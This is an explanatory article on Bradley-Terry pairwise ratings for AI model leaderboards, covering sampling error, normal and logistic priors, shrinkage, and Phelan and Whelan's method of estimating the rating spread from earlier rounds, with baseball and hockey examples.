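# Shrinking pairwise ratings of AI models toward a spread estimated from earlier rounds

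## How do pairwise votes become ratings, and why are small samples a problem?

A pairwise leaderboard ranks AI models using votes between pairs of answers. A person types a request, two models answer it, and the person votes for the better answer without knowing which model wrote which. Some leaderboards have an AI model, called a model judge, choose the better answer instead. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into one number per model, called its rating, and the leaderboard sorts the models by rating.

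Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023, is the best-known example. It had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, or some 8,000 per model (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Many leaderboards have far fewer, and a rating based on few votes can be far off. *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (Phelan and Whelan, 2017) describes a remedy called shrinkage, which pulls each team's rating toward the average by an amount that depends on how widely teams differed in the previous season. Many AI models get fewer comparisons than the 162 games a baseball team plays in a season.

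### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula behind most of these ratings is nearly a century old. Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor i a single number, its log-strength λᵢ, and sets

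P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λᵢ − λⱼ))).

The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under this formula, the natural logarithm of the odds is λᵢ − λⱼ. Two models with equal log-strengths each win half the time. A lead of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means an 88% chance.

The formula uses only the difference between two models' log-strengths. Adding 5 to every log-strength leaves every predicted probability the same, so no number of votes could determine the zero point, and a leaderboard has to set it by convention. Phelan and Whelan make the log-strengths sum to zero, while Chiang and colleagues set one model's value to zero and measure the rest from there. The choice doesn't affect predictions, but it changes what a rating means. When the log-strengths sum to zero, a negative rating means that a model is below the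 average of the models being compared, and adding a weak model raises every other model's rating.

The formula is also a strong simplification. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and Bradley-Terry replaces the 66 separate win probabilities with 11 free numbers. This lets votes on A against B and on B against C count as evidence about A against C. But as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, no set of log-strengths can reproduce a rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

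### From votes to log-strengths

The usual way to find the log-strengths is maximum likelihood: choose the values that make the observed votes most probable. Write wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j, nᵢⱼ for the number of times the two met, and Pᵢⱼ for the formula's probability that i wins. The logarithm of the probability of all the votes is then, up to a constant,

Σ wᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, summed over every ordered pair.

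Its slope with respect to λᵢ works out to Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ − nᵢⱼPᵢⱼ), which is model i's actual wins minus the wins the formula expects of it. At the peak the slope is zero, so for every model

actual wins = expected wins = Σⱼ nᵢⱼPᵢⱼ.

Zermelo's method solves these equations by starting from any guess, multiplying each model's strength exp(λᵢ) by the ratio of its actual to its expected wins, and repeating until the strengths stop changing.

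With two models, the rating gap follows directly from the vote counts. If A wins 15 of 25 comparisons against B, the fitted probability that A wins is 0.6, the odds are 1.5, and A's rating lead is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

Hamilton and colleagues call the matching of expected to observed wins the "retrodictive criterion". They cite an old defence of it, that nobody could sensibly conclude from a team's results alone that it should have won more games than it did. They reply that this defence ignores the bias that a finite number of games can bring. In the two-model example, if A and B were equally good, A would still win 15 or more of 25 comparisons about 21% of the time. Maximum likelihood makes no allowance for such luck and sets the ratings so that A's expected number of wins is exactly 15.

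### Elo points

Leaderboards seldom print log-strengths. They print something like the ratings of chess players, which go by the name of their inventor, Arpad Elo. On the standard scale, which all Elo figures below follow, 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1:

Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(odds) = (400 / ln 10) × (λᵢ − λⱼ) ≈ 174 × (λᵢ − λⱼ).

A model rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of beating it, and a 200-point lead raises that to 76%. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a leaderboard for AI models that carry out data analysis, uses this conversion and sets the average rating at 1,500. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for document parsing, uses the same conversion but sets the average at zero, which doesn't change the chances of winning because they depend only on the gap between ratings.

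The multiplier affects how large the gaps between ratings look. Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, says in a post about an extended version of its method that it normally multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000. The formulas in the post use natural logarithms. If they are taken literally, 400 points would mean odds of only 2.7 to 1, and every gap would look 2.3 times as large as on the standard scale. It therefore helps to check the multiplier before comparing gaps across leaderboards.

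The word "Elo" can also mislead because in chess it refers to a rule that updates two players' ratings after every game, on the assumption that players' strength changes over time. Chatbot Arena used that rule until LMSYS, the group that built the site, announced the move to Bradley-Terry in a 2023 post, *Chatbot Arena*. An AI model's strength doesn't change while its weights stay fixed, so a single fit to all the votes makes better use of them.

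### How far off a rating can be

Suppose a new model meets opponents of known strength, all exactly as strong as itself. Each comparison is a coin toss, and after n of them the model's share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. That is ten percentage points after 25 comparisons. To translate this into log-strength, multiply by the slope of the log-odds, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) at a win probability p and equals 4 at p = 0.5. The sampling error of the rating, s, is therefore

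s ≈ 4 × 0.5/√n = 2/√n.

The same rule follows from Fisher information, which measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) gives the information in one comparison with win probability p as p(1 − p), which is 1/4 for an even match. So n even comparisons carry n/4, and the standard error is 1/√(n/4), or 2/√n.

| Comparisons (n) | Sampling error s (log-strength) | s in Elo points | 95% margin in Elo points |
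|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 69 | ±136 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 35 | ±68 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 11 | ±22 |

Halving the error takes four times as many votes. Because a leaderboard sorts by the estimates, overrated models tend to rise to the top. If twenty models of identical strength each get 25 comparisons against opponents of known strength, the top-ranked one will, by luck alone, be rated about 130 Elo points too high on average.

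The 2/√n rule gives a standard error close to the best case, because lopsided matches carry less information (0.09 per comparison when one side wins 90% of the time, against 0.25 for an even match) and the opponents' strengths on a real leaderboard are also estimates. DSArena's results allow a rough check. Its leader, Claude Opus 5, won 324 of 366 comparisons, and the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol, won 433 of 551. Sun and colleagues put the gap at 133 Elo points, with a 95% interval from 72.5 to 195.6, which implies a standard error of about 31 points. Applying 2/√n to both models and combining the two errors gives 23. Replacing the even-match value of 0.25 with p(1 − p) at each model's own win rate gives 34, so the one-sided records seem to account for most of the discrepancy. Even with several hundred comparisons per model, the interval for the leader's odds of beating the runner-up runs from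 1.5 to 1 up to 3 to 1.

### Where comparisons are scarce

Small samples are most obviously a problem for new models. In early 2024, Chatbot Arena received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day for more than 50 models. Each vote compares two models, so if the votes had been spread evenly over 50 models, each model would have had 40 to 80 comparisons a day. Its rating after one day would have had an error of roughly 40 to 55 points.

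Splitting the votes by language or topic has the same effect on models that have been around for months. Of the conversations that Chiang and colleagues analysed, 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. A model with 8,000 votes overall would then have at most about 160 in French or Japanese, and its rating in that language would have an error of at least 27 points. Li and colleagues sorted 81,150 Arena comparisons among 30 models into ten task categories and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each. With all the data, this was enough to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, first in mathematics, belonged in the top ten. With a random fifth of the comparisons, or about 108 per model in an average category, the separate fit did not show this in any of 200 trials. The interval for Gemini's rank among the 30 models was about 22 places wide on average.

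Some votes take a lot of work. On DSArena, a voter has to compare two complete data analyses, with reports that average 13 pages, and four months of collection produced 2,038 votes on 12 models. Sun and colleagues also fitted separate rankings by the reason voters gave. Only 11% of the 1,751 votes with a recorded reason mentioned speed, or about 32 comparisons per model. Expert panels also produce few votes. If five physicians each judge 40 pairs of answers, they produce 200 votes, and splitting those among ten models gives each model 40 comparisons and an error of about 55 points. A company that privately tests a handful of candidate models on its own prompts will often have no more comparisons per model than that.

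### Unbeaten models

Maximum likelihood can fail outright when there are very few comparisons. Suppose a model has won all five of its comparisons. The formula gives five straight wins a probability of 0.53 if the model's rating is 2 above its opponents', and 0.97 if it is 5 above. A larger lead always fits better, so the maximum likelihood rating is infinite. Yet an exactly average model facing average opponents would win five in a row one time in 32.

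Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite and unique solution exists if and only if, however we divide the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from winner to loser for every comparison, the graph must be strongly connected, meaning that the arrows lead from every model to every other, directly or through intermediate models. The condition fails if any model is unbeaten or winless. It also fails if one group of models wins every comparison against the rest, which makes the gap between the groups infinite, or if two groups are never compared with each other, which leaves the gap undetermined.

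Phelan and Whelan note that a full baseball season is practically certain to satisfy the condition, but sparse comparisons of AI models may not. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, 50 models competed on 50 tasks with 4,000 comparisons in total, or about three per model on each task. The true log-strengths lay between −5 and 5. Separate maximum likelihood fits for each task had a root-mean-square error of about 20 (calculated from the total error Li and colleagues report). Errors this large suggest that many of the estimates were heading for infinity when the software stopped.

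### Priors and posteriors

The infinite rating is absurd because we know before the first vote that no AI model will beat its rivals every time. A prior expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution over the log-strengths, chosen before looking at the votes. The posterior describes how plausible each set of log-strengths is given the votes. To calculate it, we multiply the prior by the probability of the observed votes and rescale the result so that it totals one. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the set of log-strengths at the posterior's peak.

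Maximum likelihood is a special case of this scheme. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, shows that it equals the MAP estimate under a flat prior, which treats every log-strength as equally plausible in advance. Under that prior, a lead of 50 units, which means odds of more than a billion trillion to one, is as likely as a lead of half a unit.

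A normal (bell-shaped) prior centred on zero keeps the estimate finite. DSArena and *AmbiHTMLBench* already use such a prior without calling it one, because they subtract a penalty for large log-strengths when they fit their ratings. Fang and colleagues note that a penalty on the squares is equivalent to a normal prior. How much the prior matters depends on its width. If its opponents have log-strength zero, the model with five wins from five gets a MAP estimate of 1.18 (about 205 Elo points) under a prior with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.20 (35 points) under a prior with a standard deviation of 0.3.

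## What does shrinking toward a population spread do to a rating?

Phelan and Whelan model each competitor's true log-strength as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and they set the width of the normal prior equal to σ. If σ is 0.5, or 87 Elo points, about 95% of AI models would win between 27% and 73% of their comparisons with an average opponent. Estimating σ is a separate problem, and the examples below assume a value.

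### The shrinkage factor

Under a normal prior, the quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood minus λᵢ²/(2σ²) for every model i. At the peak, maximum likelihood made actual wins equal expected wins. The prior changes that condition to

actual wins = expected wins + λᵢ/σ².

After shrinkage, a model with an above-average rating has won more often than its rating predicts, and one with a below-average rating has won less often. Shrinkage treats the above-average model's extra wins as luck. Actual and expected wins both add up to the number of comparisons across the leaderboard, so the log-strengths add up to zero and no convention is needed to set the zero point.

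Solving this equation takes a computer, but an approximation gives a simple formula. Suppose we know the opponents' strengths. Let r be a model's raw rating, meaning its maximum likelihood estimate, and let s be the sampling error of r. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola, −(λ − r)²/(2s²). Adding the prior's −λ²/(2σ²) and setting the slope to zero gives

(r − λ)/s² = λ/σ²,

and solving for λ gives

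λ = B × r, where B = σ²/(σ² + s²).

B is the shrinkage factor, the share of the raw rating that remains after shrinking. Raw ratings vary because the models differ (variance σ²) and because the votes involve luck (variance s²). B is the fraction of the total variance that comes from real differences between models.

When matches are even, s² is 4/n, so B = n/(n + 4/σ²). The prior then has the same weight as 4/σ² extra comparisons against average opponents, half won and half lost. That is 16 comparisons when σ is 0.5 and 4 when σ is 1.

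| Comparisons (n) | B if σ = 0.3 | B if σ = 0.5 | B if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Shrinking barely changes ratings when comparisons are plentiful or the spread is wide. Carpenter (2018), in *The Bradley-Terry Model of Ranking via Paired Comparisons*, explains that every competitor gets the same rating as σ approaches zero, and that as σ grows without bound, the other competitors no longer influence a competitor's rating through the prior. Carpenter also simulated 50 players with a spread of 1 and 2,500 matches, or 100 per player on average. B is 0.96 for that case in the table, and the ratings with a normal prior were indeed very close to the maximum likelihood ones.

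### A new model against an established one

Suppose σ is 0.5 and a new model wins 18 of its first 25 comparisons against average opponents. An established model has won 1,625 of 2,500 against similar opposition. A third model has won all five of its comparisons. Solving the exact condition for each gives these ratings:

| Record | Raw rating | MAP rating | Raw, Elo points | MAP, Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
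| 18 of 25 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 164 | 95 |
| 1,625 of 2,500 | 0.62 | 0.615 | 108 | 107 |
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 0.48 | infinite | 83 |

Shrinking lowers the new model's rating by over 40%, to 0.54. At that rating we would expect it to win 15.8 of 25 comparisons, so we attribute its other 2.2 wins to luck. The approximate formula, B × r, gives a similar rating, 0.53 if we calculate s from the model's 72% win rate and 0.58 if we use s = 2/√n. The established model's rating hardly changes, because adding 16 imaginary comparisons to 2,500 real ones makes little difference.

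The new model leads the established one by 57 points on raw ratings but trails it by 12 after shrinkage. Given the prior and the votes, the chance that the established model is stronger is only a little under 60%. The order also depends on the assumed spread, σ. The models swap places only if σ is below about 0.59, and with σ = 1 the new model would stay ahead, 0.79 to 0.62.

The approximate formula can't produce the unbeaten model's rating, since r and s are both infinite. The exact condition gives a rating of 0.48, which corresponds to 3.1 expected wins out of five and puts the unbeaten model below the one with seven losses. With σ = 1, the unbeaten model would rank higher, at 1.18 to the other's 0.79.

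Shrinkage can reorder models only because their sampling errors differ. If every rating had the same s, they would all have the same B, and shrinkage would multiply them all by the same positive number, narrowing the gaps without changing the order. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an example with unequal errors, estimating how common toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, was in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate, 29% above what its age structure predicted, had a sampling error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut its figure to 3.5% and moved it to twelfth place. The second-highest city, at 21% with an error of 4 points, fell only to 19% and moved to first place.

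### When errors are correlated

The factor B treats the errors in different ratings as unrelated. On a real leaderboard, each rating depends on estimates of the opponents' strengths, so an error in one rating spreads to others. If luck inflates one model's rating, the models that played it also look better than they are, because wins against it raise their ratings more and losses to it lower them less.

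Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, handle this with matrices. When the prior mean is zero, their formula is

shrunk ratings = (I − Σ(Σ + A)⁻¹) × raw ratings.

Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampling errors, with each rating's s² on the diagonal and the covariances between errors elsewhere. A is the covariance matrix of the true strengths, and I is the identity matrix. Ragain and colleagues apply the formula to strengths scaled to sum to one, but the algebra is the same for log-strengths. If the true strengths are independent, A is σ²I. If the errors were also independent, each rating's multiplier would be 1 − s²/(s² + σ²), which equals B.

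The running example is American football. The National Football League (NFL) splits its teams into two conferences, and teams play most of their games within their own conference. A season's results therefore show fairly well how teams in the same conference compare, but much less well how teams compare across conferences.

The same could happen on an AI leaderboard, for instance if most older models left before the newer ones arrived. Suppose there are two groups of ten models. Each model has 1,000 comparisons within its group, but there are only 25 comparisons between the groups, all involving typical members, and the first group wins 18 of them. The raw gap between the group averages is 0.94, or 164 Elo points. If B were based on the number of comparisons per model, it would be 0.98 and the gap would hardly change. But only the 25 comparisons between groups measure the gap. The prior also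 makes a large gap unlikely, because with σ = 0.5 the difference between the averages of two random groups of ten has a standard deviation of only 0.22. The joint MAP estimate reduces the gap to about 0.21, or 36 points, while differences within each group barely change.

Shrinking this strongly is right only if both groups are random draws from the same population. If one group consists of large models and the other of small ones, a standard deviation of 0.22 is too narrow and the estimate understates a real gap.

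A leaderboard can get this effect without calculating the matrices by fitting all the log-strengths together under the normal prior, which takes the correlations into account. A single factor is enough only in balanced cases, such as a tournament in which every pair of closely matched models meets equally often. Ragain and colleagues found that shrinkage changed the order of some NFL teams, which play 16 games each, but in basketball, with 82 games per team, it did little more than move one or two extreme teams closer to the rest.

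### What makes a prior fair

A prior affects the ranking, so a leaderboard has to be able to defend it. Whelan sets out four requirements for a prior in a rating system:

1. Interchange of competitors: swapping the names of two competitors leaves the prior unchanged, so nobody starts with an advantage.
2. Interchange of winning and losing: if every win became a loss, the ratings would change sign and nothing else.
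3. Removal of competitors: the prior for the remaining competitors is the same whether or not another one is on the list.
4. Normalizability: the total probability is finite, so that it can equal one.

Several well-known priors fail at least one requirement. The flat prior behind maximum likelihood meets the first three but isn't normalizable. The Dirichlet distribution, a common prior for positive numbers that sum to one, treats winning and losing differently. The Jeffreys prior, a standard default in Bayesian statistics, depends on which other competitors are being rated. In Whelan's example, two teams meet twice, and before any results the Jeffreys prior gives a 25% chance that they win one game each. Adding a third team that plays no games lowers that chance to about 22%.

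A popular fix for infinite ratings has the same defect. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) describes the fix, which adds a fraction of a win in each direction between every pair of competitors. The method is mathematically the same as a family of priors that Whelan rejects for failing the removal requirement. Each new competitor brings imaginary games against all the others, so the shrinkage gets stronger as the list grows. By Glickman's approximation, adding half a win each way acts like a normal prior with σ = 0.58 with 12 competitors and σ = 0.28 with 50. A leaderboard that used this fix would pull its ratings closer together each time it added a model, even one with no votes.

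Independent priors avoid the problem. Suppose each log-strength is a separate draw from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has a finite total. Using the same distribution for every model satisfies the first requirement, symmetry the second, independence the third, since removing one draw doesn't affect the others, and the finite total the fourth. The normal prior meets all four requirements, and so would many other bell-shaped curves. So the requirements don't determine the shape of the prior, and they don't limit σ at all.

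They also put fairness ahead of accuracy. If a company's last five models were all excellent, its sixth probably is too. A forecaster would want to use that information, but the first requirement forbids it. Phelan and Whelan accept this restriction for individual teams and allow prior information only about the league as a whole.

### Normal or logistic

Whelan's other recommended prior is the type III generalized logistic distribution. Its density is proportional to

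[(1 + e^(−λ))(1 + e^λ)]^(−η),

where η is a positive number that sets the width. The expression in square brackets, raised to the power −1, is the chance of beating an average opponent multiplied by the chance of losing to it. The prior therefore has exactly the same effect as giving every competitor η wins and η losses against an imaginary opponent with a log-strength of zero. Glickman calls this opponent a phantom player. Any software that finds maximum likelihood ratings can apply the prior by adding these games to the data and holding the phantom's strength fixed. A set of ratings for American college hockey used η = ½ as early as 1993.

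The variance of this prior is 2ψ′(η), where ψ′ is the trigamma function. At η = 1, every win probability against the phantom is equally likely in advance, and the standard deviation is 1.8, or 315 Elo points. To match a spread of 0.5, η has to be about 8.5. If a model has met only average opponents, its rating is the log of the ratio of wins to losses after adding η to each. The record of 18 wins and 7 losses becomes 26.5 and 15.5, so the rating is ln(26.5/15.5), or 0.54, the same as under the normal prior. Five wins from five give 0.46, compared with 0.48 under the normal prior.

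The two priors affect the ratings of exceptional models differently. Glickman shows that they can have the same curvature at zero, but that far from zero the normal prior's penalty grows with the square of the rating, while the logistic prior's grows in proportion to the rating. The normal prior can therefore discount any number of wins, since λ/σ² has no upper limit, while the logistic prior can discount at most η. Suppose a model wins 98 of 100 comparisons against average opponents, for a raw rating of 3.89. The normal prior with σ = 0.5 reduces this to 2.14 and the matching logistic prior reduces it to 2.32, a difference of about 31 Elo points.

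Phelan and Whelan chose the normal prior on the principle of maximum entropy, because among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the normal adds the least further information. That makes the normal a reasonable default, but it doesn't show that the strengths of teams or AI models follow a bell curve. *A Bayesian nonparametric approach for generalized Bradley-Terry models in random environment* (Le Corff, Lerasle and Vernet, 2018) estimates the distribution's shape from the results instead of assuming it.

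### Why a biased rating can be more accurate

Shrinkage biases ratings toward the population average, so a model with a true log-strength of 0.8 will be rated lower than that on average, but its rating will vary less from one batch of votes to the next. For a model with true log-strength λ, the expected squared error is s² without shrinkage and B²s² + (1 − B)²λ² with it. Shrinkage gives the smaller error whenever λ² < 2σ² + s². With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.4, that covers every model within 0.81 of the average, or about 90% of them. For the most extreme 10%, the raw rating is more accurate on average. Across the whole population, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 69 Elo points to 54.

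This calculation assumes that σ is correct. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein found that shrinkage can help without any such assumption. Suppose we measure k unknown quantities, at least three of them, each with an independent normal error of variance 1. Leaving the measurements alone gives a total expected squared error of k. Willard James and Stein showed in 1961 how to do better. Pick any point, let S be the sum of the squared distances of the measurements from it, and multiply each distance by 1 − (k − 2)/S. The total expected error is then below k whatever the true values are, and it falls to 2 if they all equal the chosen point. Efron and Morris explain the link to priors. If the true values come from a normal population with variance τ², then (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²), which is exactly the share that the prior would remove. (They use the letter B for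 this share, not for the share that survives.)

One test of shrinkage used 18 baseball players' batting averages after 45 at-bats in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinkage kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average, measured on a scale that equalizes the sampling errors. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players. Roberto Clemente was one of the other three. He had started at .400, and shrinkage predicted .290, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season.

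James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error, so individual estimates can get much worse. Clemente was known to be a good hitter, but the rule didn't use his earlier seasons. Efron and Morris therefore tested a cap on how far the rule could move any one estimate. One version put Clemente at .351, very close to the truth. But it also moved Thurman Munson's estimate less. He had started at .178 and then hit .316, and his estimate had the largest error of all.

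The guarantee also depends on estimating the amount of shrinkage from the same measurements. When the true values lie far apart, S is large and the rule shrinks less. If a leaderboard fixes σ in advance, B stays the same however far apart the raw ratings are. Shrinking then lowers the average squared error only if the true spread τ satisfies τ² < 2σ² + s². At σ = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the true spread can be up to about 1.6 times the assumed one before the shrunk ratings become less accurate than the raw ones.

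## How is the spread estimated in one round and passed to the next?

Phelan and Whelan estimate the spread, σ, from the previous baseball season. They fit that season's ratings by maximum likelihood and use the typical size of the ratings as the estimate, σ̂. They then turn σ̂ and its uncertainty into a hyperprior, a prior distribution for σ itself, and fit the new season's ratings under it.

### Ratings and spread together

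A single season has N + 1 unknowns: the N log-strengths and σ. Phelan and Whelan start from a flat prior on σ, under which every positive value is equally plausible. The logarithm of the joint posterior is then, up to a constant,

ℓ(λ, σ) = log-likelihood(λ) − Σᵢ λᵢ²/(2σ²) − N ln σ.

The first two terms gave the MAP ratings for a known σ. The third was constant while σ was fixed, so it had no effect on them. It comes from the height of the normal curve, which contributes a factor proportional to 1/σ for each competitor. A small σ heavily penalizes ratings far from zero through the second term, while a large σ increases the penalty from the third.

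At a peak, every slope is zero. The slope with respect to λᵢ gives the same condition as before,

actual wins = expected wins + λᵢ/σ².

The slope with respect to σ is Σλᵢ²/σ³ − N/σ, which is zero when

σ² = (1/N) Σᵢ λᵢ².

So σ is the root mean square of the shrunk ratings. The two equations are coupled because we need σ to shrink the ratings and the shrunk ratings to calculate σ.

Phelan and Whelan suggest that extending Zermelo's iteration could solve the equations for the ratings, with wins − λᵢ/σ² in place of wins. But Whelan and Wodon (2020), in *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model*, point out that this doesn't work in general, because the iteration takes the logarithm of a quantity that can become negative when σ is small. For a model with five wins, a starting guess of λᵢ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, wins − λᵢ/σ² is about −0.6. A general-purpose optimizer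 avoids this problem when σ is fixed.

A second problem with estimating σ at the same time as the ratings is that, under a flat prior, the joint posterior is highest as σ → 0 (Whelan, 2018, *Prediction and Evaluation with Bradley-Terry*, a talk on college hockey). If every rating is zero, the −N ln σ term in the log posterior grows without limit as σ shrinks. Any useful solution of the coupled equations is therefore only a local peak, and with few comparisons no such peak may exist.

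### The maximum likelihood shortcut

Phelan and Whelan don't solve the coupled equations. They assume that over a 162-game season λᵢ/σ² is small compared with a team's number of wins. They then use the maximum likelihood ratings rᵢ, shifted to add up to zero, in place of the MAP ratings:

σ̂ ≈ √((1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ²).

Suppose an earlier round of a leaderboard had ten models, with raw ratings of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, −0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.9. The squares of these ratings add up to 2.5, so their mean is 0.25. The estimated spread, σ̂, is the square root of that mean, which is 0.5, or 87 Elo points. Because raw ratings partly reflect chance, this method tends to overestimate the spread, especially when there are few comparisons.

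### From an estimate to a hyperprior

The next step is to work out how uncertain σ̂ is. If a posterior is roughly a normal curve near its peak, its variance is −1 divided by the second derivative of its logarithm. Differentiating ℓ twice with respect to σ gives

∂²ℓ/∂σ² = −3 Σᵢ λᵢ²/σ⁴ + N/σ².

At the solution, Σλᵢ² equals Nσ̂², so this becomes −3N/σ̂² + N/σ̂² = −2N/σ̂². The variance of the estimate is therefore

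σ̂²/(2N),

and its standard deviation is σ̂/√(2N). For the ten models above, that is 0.5/√20, or 0.11.

This formula treats the uncertainty in σ as separate from the uncertainty in the ratings, which Phelan and Whelan justify by the large number of games in a season. Even if we knew every log-strength exactly, we would still be uncertain about σ, because a few draws from a population give only a rough estimate of its standard deviation. The formula measures only this remaining uncertainty. It doesn't include the number of votes, so it gives the same relative uncertainty for ten models whether they have a thousand votes or a million.

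A normal distribution with this mean and variance would give some probability to negative values of σ, which are impossible. Phelan and Whelan use a Gamma distribution instead, which covers only positive numbers. Its density is proportional to σ^(a−1) e^(−bσ), where a is called the shape and b the rate. Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². Setting these equal to σ̂ and σ̂²/(2N) gives

a = 2N and b = 2N/σ̂.

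For the ten models, the hyperprior is a Gamma distribution with shape 20 and rate 40. With N competitors, the hyperprior's relative standard deviation is 1/√(2N), which is 22% for the ten models and 13% for baseball's 30 teams. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the shrinkage factor B for a model with 25 even comparisons if σ̂ is 0.5.

| Competitors in the earlier round (N) | Relative standard deviation | 95% range for σ | B at the ends of that range |
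|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.31 to 0.74 | 0.37 to 0.77 |
| 30 | 13% | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

If an earlier round had only ten models, its estimate of the spread is too imprecise to determine whether a new model should keep a third or three quarters of its raw rating.

The hyperprior also removes the false peak at σ → 0 when we fit the new season. It adds (2N − 1) ln σ to the logarithm of the posterior, which outweighs −N ln σ whenever there are at least two competitors and their number stays the same. Whelan's talk gives the general condition that the hyperprior's shape parameter must be at least one more than the number of teams being rated. A leaderboard that grows from ten models to 25 would not meet this condition, because the shape would be 20 and it needs to be at least 26. That would rule out using the joint peak as the estimate,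 but not the sampling method that Phelan and Whelan use.

### Baseball's spread from 2010 to 2016

Phelan and Whelan applied the recipe to seven seasons, each with 30 teams. The last column converts their estimates to Elo points.

| Season | σ̂ | Standard deviation of σ̂ | σ̂ in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.264 | 0.034 | 46 |
| 2011 | 0.267 | 0.034 | 46 |
| 2012 | 0.316 | 0.041 | 55 |
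| 2013 | 0.289 | 0.037 | 50 |
| 2014 | 0.235 | 0.030 | 41 |
| 2015 | 0.274 | 0.035 | 48 |
| 2016 | 0.262 | 0.034 | 46 |

Baseball teams are closely matched. By the 2016 estimate, a team one standard deviation above average would beat an average team 56.5% of the time, or about 92 wins in 162 games.

Each season's estimate sets the hyperprior for the next season only. Phelan and Whelan don't pool earlier seasons, because they want to allow for trends in how evenly matched the teams are. But the hyperprior's width accounts only for the error in estimating last season's spread, not for real changes in the spread between seasons, so the method works well only if those changes are small.

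In baseball, the spreads seem to be similar from year to year. The largest change, from 0.289 in 2013 to 0.235 in 2014, was about one and a half of the hyperprior's standard deviations. The seven estimates vary by about 9% around their mean, less than the 13% that the hyperprior allows. The raw ratings for 2017 have a root mean square of 0.270, close to the 0.262 from the year before.

The spread in college hockey is much less stable, so one season's estimate is a poor guide to the next. Whelan calculated the same root mean square for 16 seasons, 2003 to 2018, and found that its logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.379, which means a typical season was off by a factor of almost 1.5 in either direction. With about 60 teams, the baseball recipe would give a relative standard deviation of 9%, around a quarter of the observed value. Some of the variation is probably luck, since a few lopsided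 records can inflate the raw ratings for a whole season.

Whelan therefore used a different, log-normal hyperprior for hockey, in which ln σ follows a normal curve. Its centre and width, estimated from all 16 seasons, put the centre at about 1.02 and the middle two thirds between about 0.70 and 1.49. This hyperprior accounts for changes between seasons, but estimating it takes a long record of comparable rounds. People running a leaderboard with only one earlier round can't measure how much its spread changes, and would have to widen the hyperprior by judgement.

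### Fitting the new season

The full model for the new season has three levels. The Gamma hyperprior describes σ, a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ describes the log-strengths, and the Bradley-Terry formula describes the results. Phelan and Whelan use the statistical program Stan to fit all three together by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples from a complicated distribution. Each sample is a complete set of values, one for σ and one for each team's log-strength, and more plausible sets turn up more often.

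A team's published rating is the posterior mean of its log-strength, averaged over all the samples, rather than the MAP rating. Ratings are closer together in samples with a smaller σ, so the average accounts for the uncertainty about how much to shrink.

The samples are also useful for predictions. Whelan and Wodon give the example of a best-of-three hockey series between Cornell and Quinnipiac in March 2018. If the maximum likelihood ratings were exactly right, Cornell would have had a 91.1% chance of winning the series. Averaging over the uncertainty in the ratings, with a flat prior, lowered this to just under 90%. The change is small after most of a season, but it would be larger for an AI model with 25 votes.

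Here are some of the 2017 baseball ratings:

| Team | League | Maximum likelihood | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Dodgers | National | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Cleveland | American | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Houston | American | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Washington | National | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Boston | American | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Philadelphia | National | −0.43 | −0.28 |

Over all 30 teams, shrinkage reduces the root mean square from 0.27 to 0.19, which keeps about 70% of the raw spread. A rough calculation puts the peak of σ's posterior for 2017 at about 0.245. With that value and a sampling error of 0.157 for 162 games between evenly matched teams, the approximate formula gives nearly the same figure, B = 0.71.

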